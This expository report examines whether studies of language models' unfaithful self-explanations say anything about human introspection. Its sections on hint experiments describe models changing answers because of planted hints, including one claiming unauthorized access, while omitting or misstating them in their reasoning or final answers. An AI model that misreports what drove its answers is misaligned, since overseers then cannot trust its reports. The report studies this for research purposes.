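# Do findings about language models' self-explanations transfer to humans?

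## What is being compared: explanations by people and by language models

A self-explanation is a person's or a language model's own statement of why they gave an answer or made a choice. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how far to believe people's self-explanations. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce them, and experiments show that these explanations often leave out or misstate what produced the answer. Some writers use these results to draw conclusions about the human mind.

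*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody named position as a reason. Anyone who said they chose a pair for its better quality gave a false reason, since the pairs were identical.

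Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, asked a small open language model from Google to continue the sequence −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Without a hint, the model correctly answered 1. The researchers then added a hint, a few lines stating that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system and that the correct answer was 0. The model switched to 0. The hint never appeared in its written reasoning, which described the sequence as one that "stabilizes at 1 after the first term" and concluded from this that the next term should be 0. Researchers plant hints so that they can be sure of one cause, but models also produce false reasoning without planted hints, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out.

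### Faithful, plausible, post hoc, confabulated

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly states what produced the answer or choice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, say it should identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, but they accept an idealized account in place of a record of every internal step. An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. Someone who multiplies seven by eight, gets 54 and reports doing so has explained a wrong answer faithfully. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, allow that models can also explain wrong answers faithfully.

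A *plausible* explanation is one that sounds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) draws this contrast for language models' self-explanations. Plausibility depends on the audience, since a doctor may reject a diagnosis that would satisfy a patient. The true explanation is sometimes the less plausible one. "I took it because it was on the right" would have been faithful for many of the people choosing stockings, but when the interviewer suggested it, nearly all of them denied it, and they usually seemed to think they had misheard or that the interviewer was mad.

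A *post hoc* explanation is one that the explainer composes after the choice. Such an explanation can be true, though people often use the phrase as an accusation. Suppose a woman caught in a downpour buys an umbrella. That evening a friend asks why she bought it, and she says that it was raining. Her explanation is true, even though she composed it hours after the purchase. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report correctly in cases like this, where the real cause is noticeable and is a plausible cause of such a choice. But they deny that the woman looked inward to find it. On their view, she applied a common-sense theory about rain and umbrellas that a bystander could also have applied. To show that she had *privileged access*, meaning information about her own processes that an equally informed outsider lacks, one would need a case in which her explanation is more accurate than the bystander's.

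Agarwal and colleagues describe post hoc reasoning in language models as a warning sign, because an explanation that comes after the decision has more ways to be unfaithful. The term has a slightly different sense in this literature, however. A model's reasoning can appear before its answer and still count as post hoc, if the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any of the reasoning.

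*Confabulation* is a false explanation or memory that someone gives sincerely, with no intent to deceive. The term comes from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give coherent, confident and false accounts of their own behavior and believe them. The term is harder to apply to a model because there is no agreed test of whether a model believes what it writes. The same paper uses the more cautious phrase "structural analog" of confabulation. Applied to a model, the term means that an explanation is fluent and false and shows no sign of a plan to mislead, whether or not the model believes it.

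Researchers also disagree about what a self-explanation should be faithful *to*. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the usual reading of the stocking study confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Position on the table was a cause. A shopper who said "I looked along the row and settled on the last one" might have described the process accurately without knowing that position influenced the choice. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't apply to a shopper who claimed to have chosen on quality, because that is a claim about a cause. A similar distinction applies to language models. The hint is a cause, visible in the model's input, while how the model got from that input to "0" is a process. A model could in principle report one correctly without reporting the other.

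### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. In the first stage of training, software has the function predict each next token (often a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of existing text, and slightly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, contrast this with human learning, which happens through interaction and with the help of other people. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so talking to the model doesn't change them.

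To answer a question, the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The text available to the model is its *context window*, which holds the question, any hint, and whatever the model has already written. Separate sessions share nothing unless someone copies text from one into the other. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which collected explanations from six models in 603 sessions, notes that for this reason no explanation could have carried over into a later session. Within a session, the model has slightly more than the visible words to work with, because it can reuse intermediate values it computed for earlier words.

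A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes before its answer. Each word the model writes becomes input for the next, so these written steps can help it reach the answer. Given a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model may first write that the third side is 13 cm, then use that number to add up the three sides and get a perimeter of 30 cm. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without such steps, but on easy problems they can have no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which someone deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

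An explanation that a user requests after the answer cannot have helped produce that answer. The model generates it as new text, word by word, as it did the answer. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers tracing its internal activity found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Asked how it had got the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude more generally that a model produces its explanations by the same process as its answers, with no access to information about that process. One sum is not enough to support that claim, but it does show that a model can use one method and describe another.

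This makes the two opening examples less comparable than they look. The shopper answered an interviewer's question after choosing, whereas the Google model wrote its reasons before giving its answer. Haiku's account of how it did addition is more like the shopper's explanation. The human equivalent of the number sequence example would be someone thinking aloud, or working on paper, with the hint in view.

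After the first stage, developers train models further by *reward*. The model produces responses, a scoring system rates them, and the training software shifts the weights toward responses that score well. In one version the scores reflect human preferences, and Agarwal and colleagues give this as one reason why model explanations sound so convincing. A rater can tell whether an explanation reads well but usually has no means of checking what produced the answer. In another version, common for models that write long chains of thought, the main reward depends only on the final answer. Yu and colleagues write it as

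R = 1 if a = a\*, and R = 0 otherwise,

where a is the model's answer and a\* the correct one. The chain of thought doesn't appear in the formula. Two responses with the same final answer earn the same reward however much their reasoning differs, so this reward does nothing directly to favor a faithful account over an invented one.

### Memory, metacognition and autonomy

Even if people and models misexplain themselves in similar ways, they differ in what they bring to the task.

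*Working memory* holds a small amount of information for seconds at a time while a person uses it. A person questioned immediately may still have in mind some of what they were weighing, but may have lost it a minute later. A language model's context window is loosely similar, but it keeps the exact wording of long documents. Shah and colleagues warn that a model's internal parts don't map cleanly onto working memory.

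*Long-term memory* is lasting storage, including a person's memory of particular events. It matters because a later explanation may depend on recalling an earlier state of mind. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and came to hold different ones. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one. It is hard for people to explain why they changed their minds if they don't remember doing so.

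*Metacognition* is monitoring or controlling one's own mental processes, for example by judging how likely one is to be right. An explainer with good metacognition might notice that it doesn't know why it chose something and say so instead of giving a reason. Models may have some of this capacity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that a model may make up claims about its own states, but reports evidence of a limited, functional awareness of them.

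*Decision autonomy* is the degree to which a choice comes from the chooser's own lasting aims and not from instruction or pressure. It affects which explanation is true. If a person did something because the boss insisted, the explanation should include that, and a list of personal reasons may be false even if it sounds sensible. Pressure can also affect the attitude the person later has to explain. In the essay experiments that Nisbett and Wilson review, people who were coerced or heavily bribed kept their old opinions, while those who believed they had chosen freely typically moved toward what they had written. Models are largely meant to follow the text they are given, so it can be hard to distinguish taking a hint from obeying an instruction.

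### Three things "transfer" can mean

In this report, "transfer" means using a result about language models as evidence for a claim about people. The claim can be weak or strong, and much of the disagreement depends on which version someone means.

The weakest claim is that models show a mechanism to be *possible*. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, present models as a testbed for "how-possible" mechanisms of introspection. They altered the internal activity of two large open models to push them toward a concept, such as bread, then asked each model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The models often reported an injected thought but named the wrong concept. In one model, three quarters of the wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people, in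 which people get a real signal that something has happened but invent an account of what it was. If they are right about the models, a fluent report about oneself need not come from looking inward at its subject. This leaves open whether people work the same way. Shah and colleagues say more generally that a match between a single model and humans provides "at most, proof of possibility".

A more useful but still modest claim is that findings about models can supply hypotheses to test on people. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) describes a procedure for doing this in research on how children learn language. The researcher first checks that a model meets certain preconditions and reproduces known experimental results, then runs simulations to generate new predictions. The same could be done for self-explanation. Young (2026),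 in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve open models and found that they acknowledged a hint least often when it appealed to their own supposed earlier answer or to a professor's opinion, and most often when it came from a leaked answer key or a grading system. People may also be more willing to admit that they used a leaked answer than that they deferred to an opinion. The model results are a reason to test this, but the evidence about people would come entirely from the human participants.

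The strongest claim is that models show how, or how often, people misexplain themselves. Showing how would require the same kind of process in both, and similar behavior doesn't establish that. As Shah and colleagues stress, two systems can produce similar outputs by different internal computations. Showing how often is also difficult, because there may be no single rate for models to apply to people. Yu and colleagues trained copies of one model with different rewards, then counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 4.8% to 34.0% depending on the reward. A general rate for people is missing too. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than their subjects' reports, but situations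 chosen on that basis still can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life.

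## When a result about one kind of mind is evidence about another

Writers who draw conclusions about people from language models rarely set out the steps. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Language models often give convincing but false explanations of their answers.
2. People often give convincing but false explanations of their choices.
3. When two systems produce similar output in similar situations, similar processes probably lie behind it.
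4. A language model explains itself by composing plausible text, without access to what caused its answer.
5. So people probably explain themselves by composing plausible accounts, without access to what caused their choices.

Experiments can test premises 1 and 2 directly. Premise 4 is less certain, because some experiments suggest that models have a limited awareness of their own internal states. But a reader could accept all three and still reject the conclusion, because only premise 3 connects models to people. Nisbett and Wilson already had evidence for premise 2 in 1977, without language models. The models are supposed to add a known process behind the false explanations, and premise 3 is the only reason to think that people share it.

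In the days of GPT-3, a writer on an internet forum came close to making this argument in full, suggesting that model confabulation is an exaggerated form of something human minds do all the time. People fill gaps in memory with a coherent story, and even the feeling of controlling one's own actions may rest on such a story. The writer offers the step from machine to person only as a "maybe". Most of the support comes from research on people, including patients with memory disorders, so the case would be about as strong without the language model.

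Other writers who compare models with people are more careful. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* bases its phrase "structural analog" on an argument from people to models, which supports no conclusion about people. Lederman and Mahowald do have people in mind when they present models as a testbed for introspection, but they limit their findings to one kind of self-knowledge, which is whether a model can tell that someone has tampered with its internal activity.

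### From similar output to similar process

Capraro (2026) coins the term *LLMorphism* for the mistake of thinking that human minds work like large language models. For most of history, fluent conversation was a good sign of a human mind. Now that models can also converse fluently, people may start to suspect that humans think like models. Capraro objects that similar output doesn't entail similar processes, and that the comparison leaves out bodies, feelings, upbringing and responsibility to other people. Some comparisons are legitimate, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but it is a mistake to treat these partial similarities as a general account of the mind. Capraro acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how many people make this mistake.

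The objection is logically correct, but it doesn't settle the matter, because premise 3 is qualified with "probably". Doctors are right to consider a positive medical test even though it doesn't entail that the patient is ill. The question is how much support similar output provides.

That depends partly on what counts as a similar process. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use David Marr's three levels for describing information-processing systems: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Premise 3 is about the procedure, which can differ between people and models even when their answers match, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

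Psychologists ran into this difficulty when they gave models tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to track what others believe. In one test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what this person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, could pass. But when Tomer Ullman changed such stories, for example by making the bag transparent, the model often missed that the person would no longer be fooled. Keller and Eisenmann also report a more generous reading, on which many of these errors came from failing to infer that people can see through a transparent bag. On either reading, passing the test didn't mean quite the same thing for the model as it does for a child. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue more generally that a psychological test depends on assumptions about how people do the task,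 and that these may not hold for a model. Asking "Why did you choose that pair?" also relies on such assumptions.

### Common descent and the extrapolator's circle

Biologists regularly draw conclusions about one species from another, and shared ancestry often justifies the inference. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, give the example of the colossal squid, a half-ton deep-sea animal that is nearly impossible to study directly. Two biologists estimated its metabolic rate from measurements on smaller squid of the same family. They found that it needs far less food than other top predators in the southern oceans, and concluded that it probably ambushes its prey instead of chasing it. Measurements on the smaller squid could support the estimate because related species tend to keep traits inherited from a common ancestor.

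Biologists call traits with such a shared origin *homologous*. *Homoplastic* traits are similar but evolved separately, like the wings of birds and insects. A fly's wing shows that an animal can fly by flapping, but it is a poor guide to a sparrow's muscles and bones. People and language models didn't inherit a way of explaining themselves from a common ancestor, so homology can't support premise 3.

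A biologist who can't appeal to shared ancestry can still argue from a pattern of known similarities. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve signals arise in the giant nerve fiber of a squid. They suggested that the same basic mechanism might operate in many other organisms, because earlier experiments had shown that changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans and even algae. The equivalent for self-explanation would be a long list of ways in which people's and models' explanations respond alike to the same changes, and a shared tendency to give false reasons is only one item on that list.

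Theorists can also build the model themselves. Vito Volterra wrote equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had prospered when fishing nearly stopped during the First World War. He knew which features of real fisheries he had included, so he could judge where the equations applied. People build language models too, but the way these models compose explanations emerged from training rather than design, so researchers have to discover it afterwards, much as they would in an animal.

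The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a deeper difficulty in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott reviews the book with language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins, poisons that some molds produce, cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People with more exposure to aflatoxins have a higher risk of cancer, but something else could explain the correlation, and it would be unethical to poison people to find out. To tell whether people respond like rats or like mice, researchers would need to know how aflatoxins act in the human body, but if they already knew that, they wouldn't need the rat studies.

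Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*, and he thinks partial knowledge can break it. Researchers found that mice neutralize the poison very effectively at one stage of metabolism, while rats and humans don't. This finding, along with similarities in how the poison damages rat and human cells, made rats a better guide to humans than mice. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), writing about medical evidence, are more cautious. They accept that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of extrapolation but say that nothing can entirely solve it.

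According to Reiss (2017), the circle arises when the model differs from its target in important ways and the target is harder to study. Self-explanation fits this description only in part. What people say about their choices is easy to study, for example by asking them to choose among four pairs of stockings and explain the choice. The process behind what they say is much harder to study than the internal activity of an open language model, which researchers can record and alter. It therefore makes more sense to test people directly to learn how often they misexplain themselves. A model could in principle help a great deal in learning how they do it, but only if its process resembles the human one, and researchers would already need to know something about the human process to establish that. Trott observes that cognitive scientists often discuss language models as "model organisms" but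 much less often discuss which inferences from them are reliable.

### Resemblance that models learn from human text

Two systems can resemble each other because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor, because they arrived at it separately, or because one copied the other. Much of the text that language models learn from contains people explaining themselves, such as reviewers saying why they bought a vacuum cleaner or musicians saying why they left a band. A model that learns to predict this text learns which reasons people give for which choices. It will then produce human-sounding reasons for its own answers, whatever process produced the reasons in people. When the resemblance comes from copying in this way, studying how the model produces its reasons won't show how people produce theirs.

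Millière and Buckner make a similar point about claims to be conscious. A person's claim is evidence of experience, though not conclusive, but a language model's claim is not evidence, because its developers trained it to imitate the way people use language.

Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, raises the same worry about errors of reasoning. GPT-3 rated it more probable that a woman called Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people make the same mistake in a famous experiment. The match might reveal something about how people reason, or the model's training text may have included the Linda problem, which is often used as an example. The stocking study is often used as an example too, so a model that seems to behave like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may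 be reproducing descriptions of them from its training text.

Copying someone's output well enough may require copying the process that produced it. Millière and Buckner think models may have learned some representations and computations similar to those people use, at least in specific domains. But text provides little from which to learn how people produce self-explanations. Suppose someone buys a vacuum cleaner because it was at the top of the page, then writes in a review that it had good suction. The review leaves out the cause of the purchase, so a model trained on it learns nothing about how that cause relates to the stated reason. The review might read the same whether the person introspected carefully or made the reason up.

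Models' learned resemblance to humans may still be useful. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices with common-sense theories that any bystander shares, and a model trained on human text should have absorbed many of those theories. Researchers could describe a choice to a model and have it predict the reasons people gave. If the predictions were good, the reasons could have come from shared theories without introspection, although an obvious true reason, such as buying an umbrella because it was raining, would be just as predictable. Ong warns that when models stand in for human participants, a method known as "silicon sampling", their answers may represent a kind of average rather than individual people. In this design, though, the model would stand in for the bystander, not the person choosing, so the experiment wouldn't depend on premise 3.

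### How much a model result should change one's mind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people have access to their reasons for a certain kind of choice, then learns that language models explain themselves unfaithfully. How much they should change their mind depends on how much more likely that finding is if people lack this access than if people have it.

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Say that the probability of finding unfaithful model explanations is 0.90 if people lack access and 0.85 if they have it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that people lack access rises from 0.50 to

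(0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.85) = 0.45 / 0.875 ≈ 0.51.

The finding that language models misreport their reasons is barely evidence about humans, because it was likely whether or not people report their own reasons correctly. Even if people always did, a model could learn to give the same reasons without having the same access to its own. For example, a model that has never felt fabric would be wrong to say "I chose it for the softer fabric," even if it learned the sentence from people who were right. If the finding has a probability of 0.90 when people misreport their reasons and 0.85 when they don't, the small gap allows for the chance that some general obstacle prevents any complicated system from keeping track of its own causes.

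With the same numbers, the opposite finding, that models' explanations are faithful, would be more informative. It would have a probability of 0.10 if people lack access and 0.15 if they have it, so it would lower the probability that people lack access from 0.50 to 0.40.

If a result were three times as likely when people lack access as when they have it, it would raise the probability that they lack access from 0.50 to 0.75. It would take about 19 independent results, each with the original ratio of 0.90 to 0.85, to raise it as much. But results from different models are seldom independent. For example, the twelve open models that Young tested presumably learned from much of the same text.

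A ratio as large as three would require a result that is hard to explain unless people and models share a process. Researchers could try to rule out copying by training a model on text with no passages in which people explain themselves, then checking whether it still misexplains its choices in the ways people do. Removing those passages would be difficult because people give reasons in almost everything they write. Millière and Buckner suggest a comparable approach for research on language learning, in which models are trained on realistic data under conditions closer to a child's instead of on huge collections of internet text.

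Researchers could also look for an unusual pattern that people and models share. Almost any theory would predict that both sometimes leave out a cause. But suppose that, after a delay, people mentioned their earlier opinions less often and other people's opinions more often, and that models showed the same two shifts as more text separated the answer from the question about it. If nobody had described this pattern before the models were trained, they couldn't have copied a description of it. Copying could still explain the match if ordinary writing contained the pattern without anyone having noticed it, so the best evidence would combine both approaches.

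### What defenders of the comparison can claim

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, calls recent work in AI a cognitive science experiment, and one of the most expensive and ambitious experiments in history. Rothschild points out that before language models, it was hard to imagine that a system for predicting the next word could write and reason so well. The models are an *existence proof*, meaning that they show something is possible by doing it.

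In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) explain what we can learn from such proofs. They distinguish a *how-possibly* explanation, which shows how something could come about, from a *how-actually* explanation, which identifies what really produces it. One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved a counter if fewer than perhaps a third of its neighbors were of its own kind. Even a preference this mild is enough to separate the two kinds. The model undermined the belief that segregation must result from strong prejudice or systemic discrimination, though it doesn't show how any real city became segregated.

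Language models can undermine the belief that nobody could give fluent, relevant reasons for a choice without access to what caused it. This supports the weakest transfer claim, that a mechanism is possible. Shoppers in the stocking study had already given fluent but false reasons, so the new finding from the models is that training on text is enough to acquire this skill.

Only a model's successes count as existence proofs. Ong points out that if a model can do something, its training must have been sufficient for it, but if a model fails, little follows, because the next one may succeed. When a model gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation, it shows that its training was sufficient for sounding convincing. It doesn't show that language models can't explain themselves faithfully, let alone that people can't.

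Models also allow experiments that nobody could run on people. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, with and without a hint, and no trial affects the next, whereas a shopper can see the stockings for the first time only once. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity, or train copies of it with different rewards, as Yu and colleagues did. Golan and colleagues (2023), writing about vision research in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, argue that artificial networks, unlike psychological theories, perform the task and yield testable predictions for any input. A verbal theory may be only that people explain their choices with common sense, while a model produces a particular sentence that researchers can compare with what people say. These advantages support the second transfer claim, that models can supply hypotheses to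 test on people, but they don't make those hypotheses any more likely to be true.

Some researchers defend deep networks as a source of psychological theory. In *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* (2024), McGrath, Russin and two colleagues criticize both enthusiasts who think these networks make older theories of the mind obsolete and skeptics who think the networks are irrelevant to psychology. Both camps assume that nobody can describe a network's inner workings in psychological terms. McGrath and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that researchers can.

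McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, use an analogy to defend looking at the workings of a computer program for facts about people. People can play chess with ordinary pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so the shape of the pieces isn't part of the game. But someone who didn't know the rules could see that the front-row pieces in an ordinary set look the same and guess that they move the same way. Likewise, tracing how a model arrives at a stated reason might suggest what to look for in people. The analogy assumes, however, that both sets of pieces belong to the same game, and it is disputed whether people and models are doing the same thing when they explain themselves.

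Millière and Buckner take the middle position that language models may be inefficient but useful tools for working out parts of how people produce language, and they call even this speculative. Much of their evidence concerns grammar and meaning, where linguists already have detailed theories to compare with what they find inside a model. Psychologists have no equally detailed account of how people compose the reasons they give, so this defense, too, mainly supports the claim that models can supply hypotheses.

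The strongest transfer claim, that models show how people misexplain themselves, requires a how-actually explanation. Suzuki and Sugawara set two conditions for such an explanation of language. The model must process the same type of input as people and broadly predict their behavior, and its internal workings must correspond to human neural mechanisms at a suitable level of abstraction. They conclude that current models fall short, but they regard the difference between how-possibly and how-actually explanations as a matter of degree. A model of self-explanation would move some way toward a how-actually explanation if, before anyone had asked the people involved, it correctly predicted which causes they would leave out.

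## Experiments on language models' explanations

Researchers can study whether a language model has access to what caused its answer without assuming anything about people. Some plant a hint in the question to influence the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Others test whether an explanation helps an outsider predict the model's answers to similar questions. A few have traced the computation inside a model and compared it with the model's own description. Explanations look much better in the prediction tests than in the hint tests, partly because the two kinds of test define failure differently.

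### Planted hints

Many of the best-known figures on unfaithful explanations come from hint experiments, which usually run like this:

1. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again in a new session, adding a hint that favors another option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switched to C.
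4. For those questions, they check whether the model's explanation, normally its chain of thought, mentions the hint.

Only the hint changed between the two sessions, so it probably caused the switch in the model's answer, provided the model answers consistently when nothing changes. The score is the share of explanations that mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to two models that write long chains of thought, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, they found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the models probably didn't omit it for lack of space.

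Young tested twelve open models with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for a ByteDance model to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The two least acknowledged hints were the model's own supposed earlier answer, at 35.5%, and the professor's opinion, at 53.9%. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A figure like 25% therefore describes one model with one set of hints and shouldn't be quoted as the rate for language models in general.

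### Thinking text and final answers

The models in these experiments produce two texts. They write a long chain of thought, often called thinking text, and then a shorter answer for the user. When Young searched both for words connected with the hint, about 87.5% of the thinking texts contained one, against 28.6% of the answers. In a follow-up, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases in which a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

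| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking text mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Thinking text doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in their thinking text but not in their final answer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 final answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in the thinking text in 19.6% of cases.

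In the 55.4% of cases, the model's own mention of the hint was in its context window while it wrote the final answer, so it didn't leave the hint out for lack of access. The nearest human case would be a shopper who thought "I'll just take the one on the right" and then talked to the interviewer about quality. But Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers seemed not to know that position had affected them at all.

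Young's first paper suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The follow-up offers another hypothesis, that the gap is a side effect of training that rewards only correct final answers. The data don't clearly support either, because a matching word doesn't show that the model acknowledged the hint's influence. The search terms included "source", "pattern" and "expert", which can appear in a long chain of thought for unrelated reasons, and a model may mention a professor's opinion only to disagree with it. A final answer may also leave out the hint simply because it is short.

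Another problem is that the follow-up selects cases by comparing the model's answer with the correct one, not with the answer the same model gave without a hint. Some of the models would have got the question wrong anyway. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong options, a third of them would match the hint by chance.

Using another language model to judge the texts avoids crude word matching but introduces other disagreements. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall scores that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a professor, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. According to the follow-up, the choice of method could make a difference of up to 30 points.

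The professor hints were among the least acknowledged when a language model did the judging, but the most openly acknowledged in the word search, where 58.8% of cases mentioned the professor in both texts and 2.4% in neither. Young warns that this reversal may come from the measuring methods and not from the models. A chain of thought that reads "the professor says C, but let me check" passes a word search, but a judge looking for an admission of influence could reasonably fail it.

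### When leaving something out is not a false explanation

Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to consider option C more closely. The model then recalls a relevant fact, writes it down and chooses C. The fact did help produce the answer, but the explanation omits the hint that led the model to focus on C, so a hint experiment would score the explanation as unfaithful.

A model's computation happens in many places at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave most of it out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that many supposed failures of explanation are omissions of this kind. They first reproduced the usual result. In three small and medium-sized models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on those chains of thought.

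One test replaced the entire chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the written reasoning must have been contributing to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains of thought in many settings, and for 60% in one setting with a small Llama model. Another test altered the model's weights to make it forget a single written step, then checked whether its answer changed. For the same Llama model, at least half of the chains of thought testable this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The paper also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

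These results suggest that the written reasoning affects the model's answer, but they don't show that the reasoning is true. Yu and colleagues' model wrote that a sequence "stabilizes at 1" and concluded that the next term was 0. Those words may well have helped it reach 0, even though they were a very poor reason for that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is about sampling. If a model leaves out the hint only because any one explanation is selective, then some of its other explanations for the same answer should mention it. They generated 128 responses per question and kept the *n* responses that switched to the hinted answer, of which *c* mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen explanations mentions it is

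faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With professor hints and k = 16, this came close to 0.9 for a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. When the hint was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares, taking more samples hardly helped.

A model can score about 0.9 even if it usually doesn't mention the hint. If it mentioned the hint in 13% of its explanations on every question, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen explanations would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 0.89. A user normally sees only one explanation, so a high score doesn't mean that the user is likely to see the hint mentioned.

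Part of this dispute is about definitions. By Barez and colleagues' standard of faithfulness, an explanation fails if it leaves out the hint that decided the answer, even if everything it says is true. But confabulation requires a false explanation, so comparing models with confabulating people requires knowing how often models state a false cause. Counting explanations that omit the hint doesn't measure this, because the count includes both false explanations and true but incomplete ones.

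Hint experiments are also becoming harder to run on the strongest models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem". If a model ignores the hint and keeps its original answer, there is no switch to explain. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

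### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need hints. If an explanation correctly states what a model bases its decisions on, reading it should help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its judgment. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. A second model, the predictor, receives both patients' descriptions and the first model's judgment about the original patient. It predicts how the first model will judge the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the first model to judge the new patient and check which predictions were right.

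Their measure is *Normalized Simulatability Gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. Suppose that the predictor is right about 70 patients out of 100 without explanations and 79 with them. Then NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means that the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A score of 0 means that they made no difference, and a negative score means that they made predictions worse.

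Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best models' explanations removed about a third of the errors. Accuracy rose less, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they gave the predictors chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

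To test whether a model's self-explanation helps a predictor more than any other sensible paragraph about heart disease would, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. This is a form of *observer control*, a comparison in which outsiders try to explain or predict the same choices as the chooser. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger.

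Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. They acknowledge that this access could come either from a model's ability to examine its own reasoning or from information about its own behavior that it picked up during training.

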